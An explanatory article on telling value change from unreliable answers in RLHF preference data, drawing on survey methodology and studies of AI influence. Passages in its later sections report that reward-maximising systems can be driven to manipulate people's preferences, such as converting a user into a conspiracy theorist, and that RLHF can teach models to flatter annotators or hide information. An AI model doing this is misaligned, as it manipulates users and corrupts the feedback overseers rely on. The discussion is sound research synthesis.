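# Telling value change from unreliable answers in human preference data

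## Human preference labels and why a repeated answer may differ

Human preference data record which outputs of an AI system people judge to be better. Developers use the data to train chatbots on matters that have no reference answer, such as tone, tact, clarity, and how to balance warning users against leaving the choice to them. The people who make these judgments, called annotators, are usually paid contractors, and most see each question only once. When researchers ask the same person the same question again, the answer sometimes differs. The person's values may have changed, or the answers may be unreliable.

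Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her 84-year-old father, who refuses to stop driving. Reply A is blunt advice to take away his keys and report him to the licensing authority. Reply B contains a plan for a conversation with him, a suggestion of a medical check, and a reminder that the decision is his. An annotator, Marta, reads both and marks A as better. Three months later she sees the same two replies and marks B as better.

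### From a judgment to a trained system

Marta's mark is data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system towards outputs that people would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to a range of prompts. The team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 comparisons, one for each pair.

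The team fitted a reward model to rankings on some 33,000 prompts. This second network takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, which is higher for replies that the contractors would tend to prefer. In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. This step uses the reward model's scores in place of Marta's judgment, so anything accidental in her answer affects training along with what she considered.

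Preference labels are collected in several formats. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, shows an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, a five-point scale with a tie, thumbs up or down, and a choice among several images. Lambert adds that in practice almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected". Those two labels don't record whether Marta found A only slightly better or found B appalling.

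For mathematics and code, developers can now often use automated checks to reward a system, and some expect human feedback to matter less as such checks spread. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat that as an open possibility, but they point out that preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, where questions like the one about the father come up.

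### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs a formula that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of the two replies. The probability that Marta prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

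If two replies have equal scores, the probability that reply A is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and 95% if it is 3 points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, and adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.05 if the model gave the reply Marta chose a 95% probability, and about 3 if it gave that reply 5%. A stray click against a reply the model strongly favours therefore changes the scores much more than a click that agrees with them.

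The probability in the formula can naturally be read as noise in the person. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers random utility models, in which a person's preference comes from a noisy utility function. In such a model, Marta has one fixed value for A and one for B. Each time she looks at the pair, a new random amount is added to each value, and she picks the option with the higher total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Louis Thurstone's older model uses normally distributed noise instead.

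On this reading, people often change their answers on close calls even when nothing about them has changed. If Marta chooses A with probability 0.73 on each of two independent occasions, the probability that she gives different answers is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%. With a lead of 3 for reply A, it falls to 9%.

This simple formula relies on strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only differences between scores matter, and choices do not depend on which annotator makes them. Transitivity here also constrains how strong preferences are. If Marta prefers A to B with probability 0.73, and B to a third reply C with the same probability, the formula implies that she prefers A to C with probability 0.88. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences can be circular because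 different qualities dominate different comparisons. Marta might prefer A to B for its caution, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its brevity.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that scores stay fixed, which matters when a question is repeated. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) call this a limitation because real comparison data differ across contexts, populations and periods. They describe extensions in which a score is a function of time. The version they give for reward models has no such term, so a developer who pools Marta's two answers fits one score difference to both, near zero, as if she had been undecided all along.

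### Disagreement with others and with oneself

A 73% probability of choosing reply A can describe two different groups of 100 annotators. In the first, 73 people would choose A every time and 27 would choose B every time. In the second, everyone is like Marta and would choose A on 73% of occasions. If each group answers once, both give about 73 votes for A, and two annotators picked at random from the same group disagree about 39% of the time. If they answer the same question again, nobody in the first group changes their answer, but about 39% of the second group do.

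One round of answers cannot separate the two groups, and a reward model fitted to that round would give them the same scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference, and that the resulting score also reflects how the developer sampled the evaluators and set up the model. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The disagreements in the other 27.4% may come from people with settled but different tastes, from people who would not repeat their own answers, or from both.

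Researchers routinely report agreement between annotators, but hardly ever report how often one annotator gives the same answer twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the main archive of research on language processing and found 56 papers, out of more than 80,000, that reported this. Many of the 80,000 involve no annotation, so the ratio overstates the neglect, but 56 is still a small number. More than half of the 56 concern machine translation, and where the interval between answers is known, most of the repeats took place within the same session.

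In the most widely used preference datasets for chatbots, too, the same person rarely rates the same output again, as Ghafouri and colleagues observe. One reason is cost, because a repeated question uses a paid judgment without adding a new item to the training set. Another is habit, since most annotation work implicitly assumes that a person's labels are stable over time, as Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) remark in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. When researchers have repeated questions, people have changed between a few percent and about a quarter of their answers.

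### The basic measurement equation

Survey researchers have asked people the same questions repeatedly for decades, and they start from a simple equation:

**answer = latent preference + response error**

The latent preference, also called the true score, is the disposition that the question is meant to measure. Nobody observes it directly. It is "true" only in the sense that it is the person's own position, whatever its merits. Response error is the part of the answer that does not come from that disposition, and it arises anew with each answer. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, apply the equation to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households. On their account, a person's answer can change because the true score has moved or because new error has occurred.

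Suppose Marta rates the two replies on a scale from −10 (B far better) to +10 (A far better), and her latent preference is +2. In the first round, an error of +1 makes her answer +3. In the second, an error of −4 makes it −2. Her answer has switched from A to B although her latent preference hasn't changed. But she would also have answered −2 if her latent preference had dropped to −3 and the error had again been +1. If the form offers only "A" or "B", her answer shows only the sign of the sum of preference and error. When the errors follow a logistic distribution, the rule "choose A when the sum is positive" is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, so the two literatures describe the same process.

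Each round of questions to the same group is called a wave, and a study with several waves is called a panel. Suppose Marta answers the same 20 pairs in two waves, including the one about the father, and changes three of her answers. Her flip rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%.

Reliability and stability are properties of a group's answers. Suppose 100 annotators, including Marta, place the two replies on the scale, and the variance of their answers (the average squared distance from the mean) is 8. If 6 units come from real differences in latent preference and 2 from response error, the reliability is 6/8, or 0.75. Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, analysed household panels from seven countries and put reliability near 0.94 for factual questions and near 0.77 for self-assessments such as satisfaction with life. A judgment about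 replies A and B is more like a self-assessment than a count of children in the household.

Stability is the correlation between the group's latent preferences at one wave and at the next, with response error removed. If stability is 0.8 and reliability is 0.75 at both waves, the answers correlate at 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. A reliability of 0.60 with perfect stability would produce the same correlation. Stability also doesn't detect a shift that everyone shares. If all 100 annotators moved two points towards B, their positions relative to one another would not change, and stability would be 1.

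"Reliability" and "stability" mean different things in different fields. Abercrombie and colleagues use "reliability" for agreement between annotators and "stability" for one annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers. In panel research, answers can flip often even when stability is perfect, and rarely even when it is low.

### What may lie behind the second answer

Labelling chatbot replies looks much like filling in a web survey, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue, and they borrow from survey research an account of answering in four steps. The respondent understands the question, searches memory for what bears on it, combines the results into a judgment, and fits that judgment to the options on the screen. Something can change at each step. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, who study moral choices, name changed values,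 new information, attention, fatigue and even the time of day. For Marta the candidates are these:

- Her values have changed. In the first wave she put the safety of strangers above the father's independence, and now she gives his independence more weight.
- Her factual beliefs have changed. She has come to think that a medical check catches most unsafe drivers. Reply B now seems to her to protect strangers too, and she cares about them as much as before.
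- A temporary shift has affected the whole session. She may be near the end of a long shift: *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites research in which annotators' performance declined with session length and repetition. Or the previous item was a reply so harsh that A and B both looked different beside it. Her other answers that day lean the same way, and by the following week the effect has gone.
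- The difference is response error. She mixed up left and right, skimmed a sentence, or found the two replies so close that a passing thought settled it. Asked again a minute later, she might well have marked A.
- She reads the question differently. The form asks which reply is more "helpful", a word that, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Marta took it as "actionable" in the first wave and as "supportive" in the second, while her opinion of elderly drivers stayed where it was.

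A person can relabel most of a text without answering at random. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. The two sets of names followed much the same sequence of functions, with one starting a step later. Because the study had only one reader, it cannot show how common this is.

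The last candidate explanation is that the set of people or items changed, which can happen without any change in Marta. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose A in the first wave. Before the second, 20 of those 60 leave, and only 8 of their 20 replacements choose A. Support for A falls from 60% to 48%, although nobody has changed an answer. Later waves may also use different items. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which the team can collect new comparisons on its latest model's outputs, train a new reward model on them, and repeat. A later round may then show the woman's question about her father with two replies that Marta has never seen.

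## What counts as a change of values

Only one of the explanations for Marta's second answer is a change in her values. To pick it out, a researcher needs a definition that repeated answers can count against. A short argument supplies one:

1. A value is a disposition that lasts and guides a person's judgments across many cases.
2. Response error does neither, because it affects each answer separately.
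3. So a shift that neither lasts nor extends to related cases is not a change of values.

By this argument, a shift in answers must last and extend to related cases to count as a change of values. A shift that does both may still be something else, such as a new factual belief.

### Answers, preferences and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "someone prefers X to Y". Marta's preference for reply A concerns two texts, while her concern for an old man's independence is relevant to thousands of such pairs, most of which she will never see. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. It describes values as relatively persistent and as guiding choices across domains. It also cites evidence that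 values differ between generations and that people's priorities shift as they age, so "lasting" can't mean permanent.

A lasting change in one latent preference can be too narrow to count as a change of values. For example, Marta might decide that relatives should never report a driver to the authorities, and still think so a year later, while her judgments about every other conflict between safety and freedom stay the same.

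The definition also assumes that people have dispositions separate from their answers, since an answer can be mistaken only if there is a disposition to misreport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing debate about whether "preference" in economics means a mental state or a separate theoretical concept. If a preference were only a summary of choices, Marta would have preferred A in the first wave and B in the second, and neither answer would have been an error.

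### Brief convictions and lasting biases

People can sincerely change their minds for a short time. Suppose an elderly driver injures Marta's neighbour. For ten days Marta puts safety above independence in every case she judges, meaning each answer, and then she drifts back. Her shift extended to related cases, so the argument above does not rule out a change of values, but it does not establish one either. From her answers alone, those ten days look like a temporary shift brought on by mood. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which hunger and arousal altered how impatient people were and how they evaluated risk, and such states would also affect many answers at once.

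A shift counts as a change of values only if it lasts. Without this requirement, one could say that Marta's values changed twice. The requirement is partly practical, because people will use a model trained on her answers for months, and a ten-day conviction will be out of date for most of that time, however sincere it was. How long a shift must last depends on the use, and researchers should state the length they chose before looking at the answers.

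Response error is unlikely to shift several related answers in the same direction at once. For example, Marta might judge four related pairs, in which an old man wants to keep driving, live alone, refuse an operation and manage his own money. Her settled view favours safety, but error leads her to pick the reply favouring independence 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four answers favour independence in the same wave is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If she has come to care much more about independence, all four should move together. Four changed answers are therefore strong evidence against independent error, but not against a bad day that affects the whole session.

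A lasting bias is harder to tell apart from a change of values, because it persists and extends to other cases just as a value does. If Marta falls into the habit of picking the longer reply, the habit affects every pair in every later wave. Repeated questions cannot expose it, since anything that recurs in her answers counts as part of the true score. A shift in her answers can therefore be lasting and broad without being a change of values.

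A researcher can also pad the shorter reply without changing its content, or swap the replies' positions on the screen, and see whether Marta's choice follows the padding or the position. Another check is to show her the pattern and ask whether she stands by it. If she answers that length has nothing to do with quality, the habit was a bias. If she says that a longer reply shows more care, it starts to look like something she values. Kanwal and Tran make such reflective endorsement one of their conditions for acceptable preference change. Her endorsement doesn't settle every case, because it is also an answer and is subject to response error.

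### Five cases

**An annotator switches her answer, then switches back.** Marta judges the same pair in three waves and chooses A, then B, then A. If she would choose A 80% of the time, the probability of this sequence is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12.8%. Among 20 such pairs, we would expect two or three to show it even though nothing about her has changed. Two real changes in opposite directions would produce the same sequence, but then her answers to related pairs should also have shifted in the middle wave. If they didn't, response error is the better explanation. The sequence A, B, B doesn't prove change either, since error alone produces it 3.2% of the time. Distinguishing change from error requires statistical tests of persistence.

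**An annotator learns a medical fact.** Marta reads that medical checks catch far more unsafe drivers than she had assumed. Suppose she assigns a weight of 10 to preventing a crash and 4 to preserving the father's independence. She thinks reply A has a 0.9 chance of preventing a crash but would take away his independence, so A scores 9. She thinks B has a 0.4 chance of preventing a crash and would preserve his independence, so B scores 4 + 4 = 8. The new fact raises her estimate for B from 0.4 to 0.7. B now scores 7 + 4 = 11, and she switches to it.

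Marta would also have switched if she had learned nothing and her weight on independence had risen from 4 to 6, because B would then score 10. Either change would last and would extend to other cases about driving. A researcher can tell them apart by asking about a father who wants to keep living alone after several falls, where no medical check is involved, because only the new weight affects that judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* entry describes a related distinction, due to Georg Henrik von Wright, between extrinsic preferences, which rest on reasons, and intrinsic ones, which do not. The medical fact changed one of Marta's reasons for preferring A, but not what she cares about for its own sake.

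**An annotator tires and attends to a single feature.** Late in a session, Marta stops weighing tone, accuracy and tact, and picks whichever reply mentions a doctor. Keswani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of kidney allocation, where some participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They suggest that mental fatigue may have led people to save effort, or that people may have worked out through practice what mattered to them, in which case the simpler rule is their considered view. The choices look the same either way, so it helps to check what Marta does when she is rested. If she also uses the single feature first thing in the morning, fatigue is less likely to be the cause. If she uses it only at the end of each session, the fatigue keeps recurring and she has not formed a new disposition.

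**An annotator gets new guidelines.** The developer tells Marta that "helpful" now means "leaves the decision to the person concerned". Her answers change immediately on every pair where the new definition matters, and stay changed for as long as the guidelines apply. She may still think the new rule is foolish. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports a related result.

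In that 2025 paper, researchers reworded the question they asked annotators so that the answers would fit a particular mathematical model of preference. One rewording made the reward function learned from the answers more accurate, and another gave mixed results. The annotators' values need not have changed, because they were answering a different question. In Marta's case, too, the change is in how her answers relate to her preferences, which is a separate measurement problem.

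**An annotator comes to prefer flattering replies.** After months of talking to a chatbot that agrees with her, Marta marks agreeable replies as better, whatever the subject. The shift is lasting and broad, and she may defend it by saying that people deserve encouragement. It passes every check so far, but people worry about where it came from, and recent experiments show how far AI use can shift preferences in this way.

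### Trials in which AI use changed preferences and opinions

One person's answers can shift for many reasons, but random assignment makes it possible to identify the effect of a treatment on a group. Response error affects the treated and comparison groups alike, so a difference between their averages that is too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment. That difference does not show which individuals changed.

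Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, with one group discussing personal topics, another non-personal topics, and a third anything they liked. Before and after the trial, 981 people said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open-ended group, but fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial, reports that participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.32 minutes a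 day.

Shi and colleagues designed the month-long trial partly because their own five-minute experiments could not separate a durable change from a recency effect. In those experiments, 70.1% of people who had just talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had just talked to a stranger. The longer trial only partly solves this problem, because the final survey came at the end of the month of daily use and nobody was surveyed again after they had stopped. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained after dropouts and exclusions for reasons such as missed daily tasks.

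Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activations to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At the end, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions scored 5.83 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on their intention to seek AI companionship. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

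People's liking moved the other way. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. An annotator who rates a warm reply once is giving the equivalent of a first-session rating. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically train on, overstate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run.

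Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to Marta's flattery case, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI (one that actively affirmed the user's views), a neutral AI, a challenging AI, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. People generally preferred advice from friends and family to the AI's, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although it spent no less time with other people.

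In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people were 13% more likely to say they would reuse a sycophantic model after one interaction. Many people, then, like flattery from the start. Neither paper tested whether months of flattery make people mark flattering replies as better, as the case supposes.

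Some studies of political persuasion have measured opinions again long after the conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems argue for positions on British policy in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, then re-surveyed 2,782 people five to ten months later. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI had moved agreement by 12.9 points immediately afterwards, and 1.9 points remained at the later survey. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. A researcher who measured opinions only at the end of the conversation would have mistaken a mostly temporary shift for a durable one. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026),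 a study of manipulative chatbots, measured beliefs only right after the conversation and lists as a limitation that the shifts could be real revisions or passing compliance.

Some effects last longer. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a trial with 400 people in which an AI-led dialogue raised intellectual humility, and the advantage over the control group was the same after 14 days as immediately after the dialogue. Intellectual humility is a general disposition, so this result is closer to a change of values than a shift on one policy is, although two weeks is still a short time.

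### Which preference a system should follow

Whether Marta's values have changed is a separate question from whether a chatbot should follow her new answers, and the five cases show that the two answers can differ. With the new guidelines, her values have not changed, but the developer wants the system to follow her new answers. With the medical fact, her values have not changed either, and following her new answer makes sense as long as the fact is true. If the evidence shows that she really has come to prefer flattery, many people would still hesitate to have a chatbot flatter her.

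There are four main positions:

- **Follow the latest preference.** Marta is the one who has to live with the system now, and her later judgment may rest on more experience. Keswani and colleagues point to training methods that give recent choices more weight, and consider them appropriate when the change is legitimate.
- **Follow the earlier preference.** This protects people from changes that the system itself brought about, and it respects commitments they made in advance.
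- **Follow the considered preference.** The system should do what Marta would want after reflection, with good information and without fatigue. Somebody then has to decide what counts as good reflection.
- **Follow none of them yet.** Keswani and colleagues suggest that some people with unstable answers have not formed a preference, and that researchers should go on showing them cases until they have.

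*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the problem mathematically. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food, so the assistant can respect either her earlier wishes or her present ones.

The usual model of an AI system's decisions is a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, moves to a new state and receives a reward from a fixed function $R$. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward function $R_\theta$ depends on it, and the system's actions can alter it. Over $H$ steps, the system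 then maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and the designer has to decide which $\theta$ goes into the formula. With $\theta_t$, each action counts as the person sees it at the time. With $\theta_0$ everything counts as the person saw it at the start, and with $\theta_H$ as the person sees it at the end. If no single way of acting is best under every $\theta$ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

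Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the idea at first, so he scores the first step of influence at −100. Once he has changed, he welcomes more influence and scores each further step at +100. Doing nothing scores 0 with the original Bob. Influence totals 0 over two steps and +100 over three, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made at the time, will convert him if it plans over three steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can switch from one to the other but not back. If the switch makes a higher long-run average reward possible, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause it.

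Using Bob's initial preferences prevents this only if he starts out uninfluenced. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the system will work to keep him one. Serving initial preferences can also lead people into lives they will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

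Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards moving people to states that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulation can score well |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Entrenches early views, or leads to a life the person comes to hate |
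| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the natural course of preferences unchanged | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
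| Privileged | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a way of acting only if every possible version of the person finds it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among those options, it picks one where no alternative would be better for some versions without being worse for others. ParetoUD would rule out flattering Marta if the Marta of the first wave would rather have no chatbot than a flattering one.

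Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A system trained this way may learn to win annotators over by flattering them or hiding information. They also observe that people's intuitions can reverse when the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. For example, many people would welcome the influence on Bob if it were a good education. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change is legitimate, just as we can't tell why Marta changed from her choices alone.

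Later work has extended the problem more than it has solved it. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) applies it to groups, whose overall preference can shift because members change their minds or because the membership changes. It also notes that people have preferences about the order of events, such as dessert after the main course, which a snapshot can't capture. Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should govern how preferences change rather than look for the right snapshot, so that people's values stay coherent, well informed, open to reflection and protected from manipulation. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose. This approach fits the flattery case better than choosing between the earlier and the later Marta, because it focuses on how the chatbot changed her. But someone still has to make the hard judgment of where persuasion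 ends and manipulation begins.

This difficulty predates AI. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli discuss how a person can choose rationally when the choice may alter their own preferences, as becoming a parent can. A prospective parent also has no neutral set of preferences by which to decide.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows the person's reward functions and how they change. Even then they find no neat solution, which they take as a sign that the difficulty is not just measurement. In practice, a developer has to infer both from answers like Marta's. If her switch from A to B was response error, a system built to track her changing preferences would record a change that never happened, then follow it or resist it for no reason.

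## Why people answer the same question differently

When researchers ask people the same political question twice, about one person in four gives a different answer. That share has barely changed since the 1940s, and it is about as high when researchers ask again only a few minutes later. To tell whether Marta's switch from A to B reflects a change in her, researchers need to know how often, and why, people switch when nothing about them has changed.

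### The flip rate and its three conditions

Suppose $N$ annotators each judge the same pair twice. Write $C_{i1}$ and $C_{i2}$ for annotator $i$'s two answers, with 1 for reply A and 0 for reply B. Let $D_i$ equal 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. The flip rate is the average of $D_i$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i, \qquad D_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C_{i1} \neq C_{i2}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

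Jenke and King (2026), in *Who’s to Blame for Survey Instability*, define it this way and spell out three conditions that earlier researchers had mostly left unstated. A study has to meet all three before its flip rate shows how often people answer differently for no outside reason:

- **No material change.** Nothing happened between the two answers that gave the person a reason to switch. If Marta read about medical checks for drivers in the meantime, the study fails this condition.
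- **No memory.** The person does not remember the question or the first answer. If Marta remembers choosing A, she may choose it again just to be consistent.
- **Dropout unrelated to instability.** The people who leave before the second wave would have changed their answers as often as the people who stay.

A longer interval between the two askings reduces the effect of memory but makes real change more likely. Marta may well recognise the two replies about the old man after five minutes, and she probably won't after six months. But in six months her own father may have had an accident, or one may have been widely reported in the news. Memory usually lowers the flip rate and real change usually raises it, so the two errors can partly cancel unnoticed.

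A long wait also gives people time to drop out, which can lower the flip rate even if nobody becomes more consistent. Suppose 60 careful annotators each have a 10% chance of changing their answer and 40 hurried ones each have a 40% chance. The flip rate for all 100 is 22%. If half of the hurried group quits before the second wave, it drops to 17.5%.

Jenke and King used the earliest panel with good enough records, a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, to compare the vote choices that people reported a month apart. They calculated a range to allow for dropout, and found that between 11% and 33% of the choices had changed.

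### How much switching chance alone produces

The calculation that gave Marta a 39% chance of switching works for any probability $p$ of choosing A, provided that her second choice does not depend on her first. Her expected flip rate is the probability of A followed by B plus the probability of B followed by A:

$$\Delta_i = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.7$, the chance that two answers to the same question differ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and with $p = 0.9$ it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A person who picks A nine times in ten has what most of us would call a clear preference, but still gives different answers to almost one in five repeated questions.

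| Probability of choosing A | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |

Chance alone cannot push the expected rate of changed answers above 50%. A higher rate means that something else is making the two answers differ. For example, if Marta always clicks on the left and a researcher swaps the positions of the replies, her answer will change every time even if her preferences don't.

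### Absent opinions or vague questions

The political scientist Philip Converse offered the bleakest explanation in 1964: many people have no real opinion on the question and answer as if at random. Interviewers had asked a panel of Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side from one wave to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had been drifting gradually, the 1958 answers should have predicted better.

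Converse concluded that the public consists mainly of two groups: people with fixed opinions, and people who have no opinion on the matter and answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Answers from the second group are called non-attitudes. Answers across the three survey waves fitted this model almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, but less well on the others.

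The model makes the public look very uninformed. If 35% of people switch sides, and the only ones who switch are people answering at random, who do so half the time, then 70% of the public must be answering at random. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply that used the same panel, rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans have true attitudes. It argued, among other things, that a real attitude can produce varying answers.

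Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency to vague questions instead. On this account, people do have settled positions, but the questions and answer options are so vague that people have to guess where their positions belong on the scale, and their guesses vary. Achen estimated the size of this measurement error, applied the estimate to the earlier findings, and found that nearly all of the inconsistency could be attributed to the vague questions.

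A flip rate of 35% fits this account just as well, because we would see the same rate if everyone had a real preference and expressed it 77% of the time. Since the flip rate can't settle the dispute, researchers looked at who was switching. If Achen was right, informed and uninformed people should switch about equally often, because a vague question is vague for everyone.

### Answers drawn from conflicting considerations

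Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, were dissatisfied with both accounts. They thought Converse's claim was too extreme for ordinary issues. They also objected that nobody had said what "measurement error" consisted of, even though it made up half or more of the variance in typical attitude questions.

Their own theory has three axioms. On most issues, most people hold opposing considerations, which are reasons for favouring one side or the other. People answer by averaging the considerations that are on their minds at that moment. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, but recently used ones are more likely to. Marta, for example, has no opinion about this particular pair, but she believes both that dangerous drivers should be stopped and that old people should run their own lives. If she thinks of a child on a crossing, she picks A, and if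 she thinks of her proud grandfather, she picks B.

The theory leads to the same formula as before. If 80% of a person's considerations favour one side and the person answers from one drawn at random, then $p = 0.8$ and the expected flip rate is 32%. A person who averages many considerations will answer more consistently, because the average varies less than a single draw. That would explain why people who know more about politics, and so have more considerations to draw on, give more stable answers.

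To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used two rounds of interviews, in May and June 1987, about government job guarantees, public services and aid to Black Americans. Half of the respondents described their thoughts after answering, and the rest did so before answering. In May, one teacher demanded more public spending because the schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

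Some people explained their answer to the question about aid to Black Americans after giving it. Of those whose remarks all pointed the same way, 96% gave the same answer in both months, compared with 57% of those whose remarks were evenly split. But the evenly split group had only seven people, and the comparison is partly circular, because someone who switches sides and then justifies each answer will have a mixed set of remarks. The pattern was weaker when people gave their thoughts before answering. On public services, 54% of people with evenly split remarks gave the same answer both times, compared with 73% of those whose remarks all pointed the same way. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker pattern to mistakes in classifying the remarks, since coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of them.

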